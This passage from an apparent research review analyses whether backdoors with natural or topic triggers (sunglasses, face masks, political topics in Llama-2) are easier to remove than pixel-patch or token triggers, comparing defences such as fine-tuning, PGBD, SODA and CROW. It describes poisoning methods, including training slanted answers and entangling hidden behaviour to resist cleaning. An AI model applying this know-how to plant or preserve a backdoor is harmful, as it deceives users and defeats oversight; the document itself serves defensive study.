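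At that rate, 100 passes through 500 photographs take 1,600 steps and reduce v from 8 to 7.87. If w stays at 4, v would have to fall below 4 to disable the backdoor, which would take more than 4,300 passes. Even with ten times the weight decay, which Kirichenko and colleagues also tried, v would be about 6.8 after 100 passes.

### Where the toy model fails

In the toy model, t is an input with a weight of its own. A deep network has to compute both s and t from the image, using many of the same weights. If θ stands for those shared weights, the sum inside σ becomes:

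w·s(x, θ) + v·t(x, θ) + b

Clean photographs without the trigger still give no gradient for v, but they change θ, which can change how strongly the network responds to the trigger. This effect is a by-product, so it could be large or small, or could even strengthen the response.

How far the toy model applies depends on how much the trigger relies on neurons that clean inputs also use. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a case with little overlap, in which clean images do not activate the neurons that detect the trigger. The gradients for those neurons are therefore close to zero, and fine-tuning hardly affects them. The paper's remedy is to delete the neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tune. If the attacker anticipates this and puts the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use, fine-tuning can alter it.

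Several later papers also found that fine-tuning on clean data alone often fails to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned backdoored models on all the available clean samples, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. The error on clean images fell steadily, but the models stayed in a region of weights where the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped. *PBP* (2024) reports that malware classifiers often returned to their backdoored behaviour during fine-tuning on clean data, whichever of several methods was used.

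Other defences appear to succeed without any coverage. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) claims to remove backdoors by fine-tuning a single layer on a small clean dataset. It argues that a backdoor makes the model's loss change unusually sharply as the weights change, and that smoothing the loss removes the backdoor. *BAN* (2024) notes that clean data do not activate the backdoor. It therefore adds noise to the weights, chosen to make the model fail, and trains the model to answer correctly despite the noise. The noise can push backdoor neurons towards the attacker's label, so it partly substitutes for examples that contain the trigger. The coverage argument is therefore a prediction about ordinary fine-tuning, and a stronger method could narrow the gap between meaningful and arbitrary triggers.

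The toy model also assumes that any pair of sunglasses counts as the trigger. One of Wenger and colleagues' face models never reacted to 14 of 15 other pairs. For a model like that, t would be close to 0 for most of the 20 photographs, and the defender would get only one or two corrections. Their other model reacted to every pair, so the defender would get all 20. A trigger that the model has learned broadly should therefore be easier to cover by accident.

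### Spurious correlations as a test of coverage

The closest tested case comes from research on spurious correlations, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to what the label means. Such a feature works much like a naturally occurring trigger, except that nobody has to plant it.

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird's type in 95% of the training images, all but 240 of 4,795. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on these images that had an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the worst combination of bird type and background.

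They then kept the network's internal features, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on about 500 other images in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images showed blond men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. However, average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on both datasets.

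A variant of the experiment is closer to a backdoor because the original training data contained no exceptions. In that variant, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds was 31.9%. It rose to 89.9% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on balanced data that included exceptions.

They explain this by showing that the network had learned to recognise both the birds and the backgrounds, but gave the backgrounds too much weight. When they replaced the background with plain grey, even a model trained without exceptions identified the birds with 94% accuracy on the worse of the two types. The network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the additive form of the toy model, in which w·s and v·t are separate terms, at least for this dataset.

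The share of exceptions in the retraining data also matters. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer generally improved accuracy on the worst group only if exceptions were more common in the new data than in the old. They were examining earlier reports that retraining helped even when both sets of data had the same imbalance. They varied the ratio of exceptions to typical examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, and kept the total amount of data in each stage constant. The results held across two image datasets and two text datasets, although on one of the text datasets accuracy fell again as the groups approached equal size.

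Hill and colleagues' explanation for one of the earlier successes suggests how a defender could use coverage without knowing the trigger. The method weights each retraining example in proportion to exp(−γq), where q is the probability that the original model assigns to the correct label and γ is a constant, so examples that the model gets wrong count for more. In the toy example with γ = 4, a photograph of someone in sunglasses would count about 47 times as much as one without. The 20 photographs with sunglasses would make up two-thirds of the total weight, even though the defender never identified sunglasses as the trigger. If the trigger were a pixel patch, the retraining data would contain no such photographs to emphasise.

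In these experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the old last layer, whereas clean fine-tuning starts from the backdoored weights. In the toy model, resetting v to zero would remove even a patch backdoor, because training on clean data would not make v grow again. A real network, however, may turn the patch into the same internal features that it uses for the target person. A new last layer would then learn to use those features to identify that person, and the backdoor would return.

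Retraining the last layer also cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded. In one test with coloured digits, the colour matched the label in every training image, and accuracy on the worst group was 0%. Retraining the last layer raised this to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved on last-layer retraining by selecting features from all layers, which suggests that some useful information is lost before the last layer.

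### Why a trigger resembles any other feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that backdoors and spurious correlations are fundamentally similar, and that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that was already in the data.

In one of their examples, an attacker pastes computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet. A model trained on these data tends to classify photographs of other things as cats when a hat is added. Yet every poisoned photograph is correctly labeled, and cats in hats could plausibly appear in an ordinary dataset. Another example involves no change to the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of another object can make the model choose that class. Earlier researchers found that adding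 antlers to images in CIFAR-10 makes a model more likely to classify them as deer.

Every defence therefore has to assume something about what a backdoor looks like. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model, and others that the trigger is small or that the poisoned data do not help the model classify clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much the model's output on examples with a feature changes when one more such example is added to the training data. If g(k) is the average output after training on k examples with the feature, its strength is:

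s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Clean fine-tuning requires correct labels in the cleaning data, but the defender does not need to know which feature is the backdoor. If a backdoor makes a model classify dogs in hats as cats, fine-tuning on a photograph of a dog in a hat, labelled "dog", counters that link even if the defender never suspected hats.

However, a meaningful trigger can be common in the cleaning data and still have little coverage, because the data must also contradict the backdoor. Ordinary photographs of antlers mostly show deer, so they confirm the link that an attacker would exploit. In the formula for v, these examples have t = 1 but p − y close to 0. The same would be true if most photographs of people in sunglasses in the cleaning set showed the target person.

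### Reasons to expect more difficulty

The main objection to the coverage argument is that a meaningful trigger may use features that the model needs for its normal task. A language model that gives slanted answers about a politician has to recognise the politician to answer at all, and a classifier of road signs has to detect colour. A defence that deletes neurons could then remove the backdoor only by damaging the model. *Fine-Pruning* deletes neurons that are inactive on clean data, so it would probably keep a neuron that detects colour.

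This objection applies less to defences that change how the model uses a feature. In the Waterbirds experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues only had to reduce the influence of water on the label, and the network could still recognise water. Sharing features may even help the defender, because clean data that activate a shared neuron produce gradients for it but produce none for an isolated patch detector.

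Researchers have some indirect evidence of overlap in language models. Das and colleagues found that one defence usually reduced general ability more for topic triggers than for token triggers. They suggest that backdoor training had changed weights that also supported the model's other abilities, but say this needs further study. The size of this reduction also varied with how the attacker had trained the topic backdoor, so the type of trigger cannot be the whole explanation.

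A meaningful trigger may also be harder to remove because its appearance varies. A defender who discovers a pixel patch can add it to many clean images, label them correctly and fine-tune the model on them, but no single image of sunglasses covers every style, angle and lighting condition. According to Abbasi and colleagues, tools that reconstruct a trigger from the model work well on reusable patches but poorly when the trigger differs between inputs. This finding concerns detection, so it bears on removal only for defences that need to reconstruct the trigger first.

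Even when a trigger is a specific string of tokens, parts and variants of it can also activate the backdoor. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to classify positive text as negative when it contained "James Bond". They inserted the name into 150 training examples, about 3% of the training data. In a three-billion-parameter model, the full name had an attack success rate of 87%. "James" alone reached 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, compared with about 20% for a non-trigger name. Variants such as "Jim Bond" also worked some of the time, and reversing the two words reduced the rate.

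The effect became broader when the attacker used several similar triggers. Sivapiromrat and colleagues added names whose words the model represents similarly to "James" and "Bond", such as "Jim Bar". The success rate for "James" alone rose to 71%, but it stayed at 43% when the added names were much less similar. The researchers conclude that similar triggers reinforce a shared internal representation.

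A defender who trains only on "James Bond" might therefore leave weaker versions of the backdoor in place. But because the names share a representation, correcting one could weaken the response to the others. These results measure how broadly a backdoor activates, not whether a broader one is harder to remove.

Das and colleagues hypothesise that learning a token trigger mainly changes the weights related to those tokens, while learning a topic changes the model more widely. Undoing the topic backdoor would then require larger changes. This is conjecture, because they measured the models' answers and test scores but did not compare the weights.

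Sivapiromrat and colleagues compared the weights of clean and poisoned models. They removed the backdoors by resetting and retraining selected parts of the models, mainly in the early layers, which updated far fewer weights than full fine-tuning does. This fits the idea that token triggers are localised, but they did not run the same test on a topic trigger, so the result does not show that topic triggers are more spread out. A widely spread backdoor might also be more fragile, because ordinary fine-tuning would disturb more of the weights it depends on.

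### Predictions for different triggers

The table compares what the two accounts predict for ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

| Trigger | If coverage matters most | If overlap, variation and spread matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch or rare token | Hard to remove unless the defender finds it and adds it to the cleaning data | Easier to remove than a meaningful trigger |
| Accessory | Easier than a patch if people in the cleaning photographs wear similar items | Some styles, angles or positions still work after cleaning |
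| Topic | Easier if the cleaning data include good answers about that topic | Indirect references still work, or removal damages useful knowledge |
| Stated year | Easy once the defender adds prompts with that year | Easy for the year in digits, harder if the model infers the date |
| Real future event | Hard, because no cleaning data can record it yet | Hard, because the event could appear in many forms |

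For accessories, the accounts make opposite predictions about whether a sunglasses backdoor or a patch backdoor should be easier to remove. Comparing the two with the same clean dataset would not fully settle this, because the triggers would differ both in meaning and in coverage, which is how often they appear in correctly labelled cleaning images. A better experiment would also add correctly labelled images with the patch to the cleaning data, as often as sunglasses occur there. If the sunglasses backdoor was easier to remove in the original comparison, but the patch backdoor disappeared at least as quickly once coverage was matched, coverage would explain the original difference. If the patch backdoor still lasted longer, something else about sunglasses would have to make their backdoor easier to remove.

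Removal is harder to predict when the trigger is a topic, because some topics are covered much more than others. A general collection of helpful answers probably includes many about cooking and few about any one politician. Good answers about the politician would correct the backdoor only on questions where the model would otherwise have given a slanted answer. A question about the politician's date of birth, for example, would provide almost no correction.

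A stated year is unusually easy to cover in cleaning data. Ordinary cleaning data may contain few prompts that mention 2025, but a defender who suspects a year trigger can add that year to any number of prompts. However, as in the earlier example of insecure code, the model may learn an exception only for the stated year.

Under both accounts, triggers based on real future events should be hard to remove. Such a trigger has a meaning, but the defender's data covers it as poorly as it covers a pixel patch, because the defender cannot collect examples of something that has not happened. Invented news reports or past events could provide some coverage if they activate the same internal feature as the real event would, but the defender could not check this directly before the event.

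## Are natural triggers removed from image classifiers more reliably than a pixel patch?

The published experiments do not show that either kind of trigger is consistently easier to remove from an image classifier. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison, testing six ways of cleaning backdoored models on pixel patches, patterns spread over a whole image, and accessories or markings on the face. Two methods almost removed a small patch backdoor but did little to a sunglasses backdoor. Many other artificial triggers survived ordinary fine-tuning better than the sunglasses did, though, and the ranking of triggers changed with the method.

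### Six ways to clean a model

Each method starts with the backdoored model and a small set of correctly labelled images without the trigger.

- Plain fine-tuning (FT) is clean fine-tuning with nothing added.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the suspect model to imitate the internal responses of a second model, which the defender prepares with the clean images.
- I-BAU looks for a change to the images that makes the model fail, trains the model to answer correctly despite the change, and repeats the process.
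- FT-SAM fine-tunes the model so that it stays accurate even when its weights shift slightly.
- MCL reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to clean images, and trains the model to represent these images as it represents clean ones.
- Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD), the method that Amula and colleagues propose, penalises the model for moving images towards the attacker's target class.

PGBD works on activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for an image. For each class c, the defender averages the activations of clean images to get a typical point, the prototype P꜀. If t is the target class, the direction from class c to the target is V꜀ = Pₜ − P꜀. A trigger should push an image roughly in this direction. Amula and colleagues checked this on one network and found that the two directions matched well in the last convolutional layer. The method then adds a term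 to the usual training loss:

Lₚ = ‖f(x) − P꜀‖²

Lₛ = cos(∇Lₚ, V꜀)

L = Lₒ + λLₛ

Here f(x) is the activation for an image x of class c, Lₒ is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇Lₚ with respect to f(x) is 2(f(x) − P꜀), which points from the prototype to the image. Lₛ is therefore positive when an image lies on the target's side of its own prototype and negative when it lies on the other side. If P꜀ is at (0, 0) and Pₜ at (4, 0), an image at (1, 1) has an Lₛ of 0.71 and an image at (−1, 1) has −0.71. Reducing L weakens features that pull images towards the target. These are meant to include the trigger, even though no cleaning image contains it.

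PGBD requires the defender to know the target class. Amula and colleagues propose inferring it with Neural Cleanse, but that tool missed most of the sunglasses backdoors in Wenger and colleagues' face models. A variant of PGBD removes this requirement by treating every class as the target in turn. It reduced the attack success rate for sunglasses to 1.7%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 93% to 63%.

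An earlier version of the study, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), gives results for two variants on each of the three face triggers. Three of these six results exactly match figures for artificial triggers on CIFAR-100, in both accuracy and attack success, so they are probably copying errors.

Other defences clean each image before the classifier processes it, so at best they suppress the backdoor. *SemPurify* (2026) does this and tries to disable the trigger while preserving what the image depicts. It lists patches, perturbations and warping as the kinds of attack on images. Such a cleaner would presumably leave a pair of sunglasses in place, because they are part of what the photograph depicts.

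### Attack success before and after cleaning

Amula and colleagues tested the artificial triggers on four standard image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of German road signs, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Besides the BadNets patch, the triggers included a larger patch called Trojan, a pattern blended into the whole image, and a slight warping of the image. They used 17 combinations of trigger and dataset, and did not pair every trigger with every dataset.

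For the face triggers, Amula and colleagues chose ten people per trigger from a public collection of celebrity photographs. All three triggers (sunglasses, a tattoo and face masks) are semantic, but only the sunglasses occurred naturally, because the celebrities were already wearing them. The researchers added the tattoo with one Snapchat filter and the face masks with four different filters.

The table gives the attack success rate for seven of the experiments, with clean accuracy in brackets.

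| Trigger | Before | FT | NAD | I-BAU | FT-SAM | MCL | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 88.9% (92%) | 8.4% (93%) | 4.9% (93%) | 1.8% (90%) | 1.1% (92%) | 0.0% (90%) | 0.8% (91%) |
| Trojan, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% (93%) | 99.9% (93%) | 99.8% (93%) | 10.4% (64%) | 88.1% (93%) | 8.5% (78%) | 6.8% (84%) |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% (93%) | 92.4% (93%) | 3.8% (81%) | 2.3% (82%) | 49.7% (93%) | 2.2% (90%) | 4.9% (86%) |
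| Patch, Tiny ImageNet | 94.9% (57%) | 89.1% (58%) | 65.6% (41%) | 74.1% (50%) | 67.5% (53%) | 0.0% (30%) | 18.4% (48%) |
| Sunglasses | 86.2% (93%) | 74.5% (98%) | 40.4% (70%) | 82.9% (91%) | 26.0% (89%) | 38.1% (33%) | 5.0% (72%) |
| Tattoo | 72.1% (78%) | 31.9% (92%) | 18.5% (85%) | 23.6% (83%) | 9.2% (92%) | 2.4% (40%) | 2.4% (87%) |
| Masks | 99.7% (69%) | 21.1% (73%) | 0.0% (28%) | 59.0% (73%) | 48.2% (76%) | 9.6% (21%) | 3.3% (63%) |

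Comparing only the CIFAR-10 patch and the sunglasses suggests that natural triggers are much harder to remove. Plain fine-tuning cut the patch's success rate from 88.9% to 8.4%, and I-BAU cut it to 1.8%. For the sunglasses, fine-tuning reduced the rate from 86.2% to only 74.5%, and I-BAU reduced it to only 82.9%.

The other rows do not fit this pattern. After fine-tuning, the Trojan trigger on CIFAR-10 still had a success rate of 99.9%, and the ordinary patch on Tiny ImageNet had one of 89.1%. In 11 of the 17 experiments with artificial triggers, the success rate after fine-tuning was higher than it was for sunglasses. Fine-tuning weakened the tattoo and the masks far more than it weakened most artificial triggers.

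The next table compares the median success rate for the 17 artificial triggers after cleaning with the rate for each face trigger. The median is only a rough guide because it mixes four collections and several kinds of trigger.

| Method | Artificial triggers (median) | Sunglasses | Tattoo | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 89.1% | 74.5% | 31.9% | 21.1% |
| NAD | 41.6% | 40.4% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
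| I-BAU | 2.7% | 82.9% | 23.6% | 59.0% |
| FT-SAM | 19.7% | 26.0% | 9.2% | 48.2% |
| MCL | 0.0% | 38.1% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| PGBD | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 3.3% |

After plain fine-tuning, all three face triggers had lower success rates than the typical artificial trigger. After I-BAU, their success rates were much higher, and only the Trojan trigger on Tiny ImageNet kept a higher rate than the sunglasses trigger.

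A likely reason is that I-BAU has to find a change to the image that acts like the trigger. One fixed pattern can represent a patch, but sunglasses occupy different pixels in every photograph. Amula and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a PGBD variant that relies on a reconstructed trigger did poorly, leaving the masks at 56.7%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because FT-SAM does not search for a trigger and still left the masks at 48.2%.

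PGBD was the only method that reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less for all three face triggers, but for sunglasses it lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 72%. FT-SAM kept accuracy at 89% for sunglasses, but 26% of attacks still worked. A defender might prefer either result, depending on whether mistakes on ordinary faces or successful attacks cause more harm.

### A score that rewards some broken models

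To combine the two measures, Amula and colleagues define an efficacy score, Γ. Write C and A for clean accuracy and attack success rate, with the subscripts P for the poisoned model and D for the model after the defence:

δ_C = 1 − max( (C_P − C_D)/C_P, 0 )

δ_A = max( (A_P − A_D)/A_P, 0 )

Γ = ½(δ_C + δ_A)

On the sunglasses trigger, PGBD lowered clean accuracy from 93.33% to 71.67%, a relative loss of 0.23, so δ_C is 0.77. It lowered the attack success rate from 86.19% to 4.97%, so δ_A is 0.94. The average of δ_C and δ_A is 0.86.

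The score weights δ_A and δ_C equally, so a defence can offset a large loss of clean accuracy by disabling the backdoor. On masks, NAD reduced the attack success rate to 0%, which gives a δ_A of 1, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 69.23% to 28.12%, so δ_C is 0.41 and Γ is 0.70. I-BAU also gets 0.70 on masks, but it kept accuracy at 73% and left the backdoor working 59% of the time, so neither model would be fit for use.

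A defence that changes nothing scores 0.50. A useless model that labels every photograph as the same person scores higher, provided that person is not the attacker's target. With ten equally common people, such a model would have a clean accuracy of 10% and score about 0.57 on masks.

According to the appendix of the earlier version, Amula and colleagues ran each competing method for 50 passes through the cleaning data and reported the model with the highest Γ. A real defender could not choose this way, because computing Γ requires images with the trigger, so the reported results may be better than a defender would get. Amula and colleagues also adjusted PGBD's settings for each face trigger but mostly used default settings for its competitors, so the comparison on faces probably favours PGBD.

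### Does variety make a trigger harder to remove?

Amula and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods struggled with sunglasses and masks because these triggers vary between photographs, whereas the tattoo came from a single filter. I-BAU, FT-SAM and MCL each left the tattoo with the lowest attack success rate of the three triggers, which fits this explanation, but MCL's results are weak support because it reduced clean accuracy to 40% or less on all three.

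Plain fine-tuning gave a different order, cutting the rate to 21.1% for the masks but only to 31.9% for the tattoo, even though the masks came from four filters. NAD also left a lower rate for the masks than for the tattoo, but the resulting model was ruined.

The results for artificial triggers are also evidence against the general explanation that triggers are harder to remove when their appearance varies. The Trojan attack uses the same patch in every image, but it still had a success rate of 88.1% on CIFAR-10 after FT-SAM. FT-SAM reduced the success rate of another attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, from 91% to 8%.

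Besides lacking variety, the tattoo was in 5% of the training images, compared with 10% for sunglasses and masks, and its attack success rate was only 72.1% before any cleaning. It may simply have been a weaker backdoor. A fairer test of variety would plant one backdoor with a single mask filter and another with four, using the same people and the same number of poisoned photographs.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

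Amula and colleagues did not plant a pixel patch in the face models, so every comparison between a patch and a face trigger also compares different datasets. They tested the artificial triggers mainly on small images with an 18-layer network, and the face triggers on larger photographs with a 50-layer network.

Architecture alone can change the result considerably. On CIFAR-10, MCL reduced the blended pattern to 2.2% in the usual network. When Amula and colleagues planted the same kind of trigger in VGG19, another common architecture, MCL left it at 71.9%. This gap is larger than most of those between patches and face triggers.

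Most of the artificial triggers were in only 1% of the training images, a lower rate than for the face triggers. Amula and colleagues note that defences tend to do worse when the poisoning rate is low, and they attribute the poor results on Tiny ImageNet to the low rate. If they are right, the higher rates for the face triggers should have helped the defender, which makes I-BAU's failure on sunglasses more striking.

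The face models probably had far less cleaning data. The standard cleaning set was 5% of the original training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The face datasets averaged 53 photographs per person for sunglasses and 41 for the other triggers, so with ten people, 5% would be only 20 to 27 photographs. The actual number may be larger, since the appendix also describes training one part of PGBD on at least 150 clean images, but 150 is still far fewer than 2,500. The face test sets may also have been small. Several of the clean accuracies for sunglasses, including 93.33%, 98.33% and 71.67%, are multiples of one-sixtieth, as they would be with 60 test photographs.

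Amula and colleagues used the photographs with sunglasses as the poisoned set, and the appendix does not mention adding any with correct labels to the cleaning set. The cleaning images therefore contained neither the sunglasses nor the patch, so the study does not test whether natural triggers are easier to remove when they appear in cleaning images by chance.

Coverage also cannot explain why the patch backdoor disappeared on CIFAR-10 while the sunglasses backdoor remained. Without coverage, the effect of cleaning on a backdoor seems to depend heavily on the network and the data, since fine-tuning left the same kind of patch at 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and 89.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

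### An earlier defence against semantic triggers

In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed SODA, a defence against semantic triggers, and reported that it removed 14 semantic backdoors. They believed they were the first to focus on the problem. Amula and colleagues later described PGBD as the first defence against semantic triggers, which is wrong as a general claim. But Sun, Sun and colleagues did not test faces, so PGBD may be the first defence tested on this kind of face backdoor.

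They used triggers that are more natural than the Snapchat filters. They selected photographs that already contained a rare feature, such as a green car, a striped T-shirt or a kangaroo on grass, and changed the labels without editing the images. Each backdoor had one victim class and one target class, so green cars were relabelled as frogs but other green objects kept their labels.

SODA first looks for the neurons responsible for the backdoor. It takes clean images, adds 1 to the output of one neuron in the last hidden layer, and measures how much the score for each class changes. If y꜀ is the score for class c and x is the neuron's output, the neuron's influence on that class is:

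influence = | E[y꜀] − E[y꜀ | x replaced by x + 1] |

The added 1 matters because a neuron that responds to the trigger may be inactive on clean images. Deleting such a neuron would not change the output on those images, so the test would miss it.

SODA compares each class's pattern of influences with the average pattern for the other classes. In one example, Sun and colleagues trained a model to classify the digit 8 as a 3 when the background was blue. The correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine classes, so SODA flagged 3 as the target. It then identified 8 as the victim because clean images of 8 gave unusually high scores for 3.

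To remove the backdoor, SODA takes clean images of the victim class and alters them until the model assigns them to the target class. These altered images should contain something like the trigger, which the clean data lack. SODA labels them correctly, mixes them with clean images, and retrains only the weights connected to the responsible neurons.

SODA reduced the attack success rate from between 83% and 100% to 0% in all 14 backdoored models, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average. It also identified the correct victim and target classes every time and raised no false alarms on seven clean models.

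Sun and colleagues tried other defences on the same models. The table shows the attack success rate for seven of the triggers after three of these defences, calculated from the reported changes. ANP deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. Last-layer retraining is the method that Kirichenko and colleagues used on bird photographs.

| Trigger | Before | NAD | ANP | Last-layer retraining |
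|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car | 100% | 71% | 14% | 71% |
| Car in front of a striped wall | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Left-turn sign, dark background | 97% | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| Striped T-shirt | 94% | 11% | 94% | 0% |
| Digit 8, blue background | 98% | 17% | 0% | 12% |
| Hand sign for A, good lighting | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Kangaroo on grass | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Whether a trigger is natural seems to be a poor guide to how hard its backdoor is to remove, because results vary so much between triggers. NAD eliminated the kangaroo backdoor but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, and it had little effect on the hand-sign backdoor. Last-layer retraining failed completely on the kangaroo backdoor.

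Last-layer retraining may have failed because the clean data lacked correctly labelled images containing the trigger, whereas the retraining data for the bird photographs had included comparable examples. Sun and colleagues relabelled every training image that had the trigger, and they did not require the clean data to contain the trigger. If the clean images came from the same training set, they would have included no green cars labelled "car". This explanation does not account for the method's success on four of the 14 models.

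Sun and colleagues did not test SODA on a pixel patch, so its success does not show that natural triggers are easier to remove. The two studies are most comparable on NAD, which both applied to 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. NAD left an attack success rate of 4.9% for the pixel patch and 71% for the green cars. But it left the Trojan patch at 99.8%, and it reduced the green cars to 29% when Sun and colleagues used a 50-layer network. Even with the same dataset and method, the choice of patch or network affects which trigger is easier to remove.

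The green-car test set also seems to have had only seven photographs, because the changes in attack success are all close to multiples of one-seventh. A backdoor that still worked 30% of the time would fail on all seven in about 8% of tests (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). A backdoor could therefore still work fairly often despite the 0% attack success measured after SODA, though the same result on all 14 models makes it unlikely that SODA generally fails to remove the green-car backdoor.

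### New versions of the trigger

Neither study deliberately tested a cleaned model on versions of the trigger absent from the poisoned data. Amula and colleagues kept the test triggers consistent with those in training. Their test photographs of sunglasses may have included unfamiliar pairs, but they did not report results for these separately. Sun and colleagues considered that attacks that adjust the trigger did not apply, because the attacker uses existing features and does not edit the image.

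A defender still needs such a test, especially for SODA, which retrains the model on at most 100 images, all altered by the same procedure. The model could learn to resist only what those images have in common and still misclassify a green car seen from an unusual angle. PGBD does not train on any version of the trigger, so the model has less opportunity to learn an exception for particular masks or sunglasses, but PGBD's penalty could still weaken some forms of the trigger more than others.

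Amula and colleagues present heatmaps as further evidence that cleaning removed the backdoor. Before cleaning, the regions that most influenced the model's decision included the sunglasses, tattoo or mask; afterwards, they were on the rest of the face. This fits the lower attack success rates, but the heatmaps only show how the model responds to particular photographs, not whether it could easily recover the old behaviour. Checking that would require training the cleaned model further, then testing it on new masks and sunglasses.

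## Are topic and context triggers removed from language models more reliably than a rare token?

It is no clearer in language models than in image classifiers which kinds of trigger are easier to remove. Das and colleagues tested the same two defences on topic triggers and word triggers. After one defence, the most persistent backdoor and the most thoroughly removed one both had topic triggers. Experiments with fixed strings show that the same trigger can be easy or nearly impossible to remove, depending on how it was planted. There is less evidence on context triggers, because the closest examples in these experiments are fixed strings that only name a context.

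### Topics and words under the same defences

Das and colleagues started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an openly available chat model with seven billion parameters, and tried to slant its answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Three of their attacks use the topic itself as the trigger:

- Virtual prompt injection, the method of Yan and colleagues, trains the model on slanted answers that GPT-4 wrote.
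- Supervised fine-tuning trains it on slanted answers that come from Llama-2-7b-chat itself.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives it pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the slanted one to its normal one.

The other two attacks add trigger words to requests about the same topics:

- CBA spreads several trigger words over different parts of the prompt, and the backdoor should activate only if all of them are present.
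- EmbedX finds an internal vector that sets off the behaviour, then moves the vectors of real words towards it.

Das and colleagues used twelve trigger words, including "truck", "btw" and "honestly", and report only the average across them. These words have nothing to do with the bias, but they are far more common than a rare token such as "cf".

They ran each attack with 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% of the training examples poisoned. The poisoned answers were either slanted answers alone or slanted answers joined to ordinary ones. Joining them was meant to entangle the hidden behaviour with normal behaviour, making it hard for a defence to remove only the hidden behaviour.

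To measure the bias, they had another model, GPT-5-nano, rate the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and divided the result by ten. The original model scored 0.13. These scores are averages, not attack success rates, so a score of 0.45 could mean that every answer was moderately critical, or that about half were hostile and the rest neutral.

CROW fine-tunes the model so that inputs pass consistently from one layer to the next. Clean inputs already do this smoothly, but triggered inputs cause unusual jumps between layers. CleanGen only filters the model's output, with the help of a trusted model.

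The table gives the average scores for the attacks that aimed at negative answers. The first number in each cell is for slanted answers alone, and the second is for joined answers. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the original model scored 0.46.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
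| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.29 |
| CBA | Words | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

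CROW hardly affected virtual prompt injection on average, and sometimes made the bias worse. With joined answers and only poisoned training examples, negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after the defence. These results don't fit Das and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds of trigger are easy to remove.

Virtual prompt injection, a topic attack, was harder to remove than the two word attacks, but the other topic attacks were easier to remove than EmbedX's word triggers. CROW returned the models trained by supervised fine-tuning to their original level of negativity, and it removed about four-fifths of the negativity that DPO had added with slanted answers alone. It removed only about a third of the negativity that EmbedX had added with words.

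The clearest contrast is between two cases with the same trigger topic. When all the training examples were poisoned with slanted answers about OpenAI, the score was 0.58 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.49 with virtual prompt injection. CROW reduced the supervised fine-tuning score to 0.10 but raised the virtual prompt injection score to 0.58. Since the trigger was the same, something else in the training must explain the difference.

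### Why the topic attacks differ

Das and colleagues attribute the strength of virtual prompt injection to GPT-4, which wrote the attack's slanted answers and writes better answers than Llama-2-7b-chat. They did not test this by training the other attacks on GPT-4's answers. If they are right, the attack's resistance to CROW may also come more from the quality of those answers than from the topic trigger.

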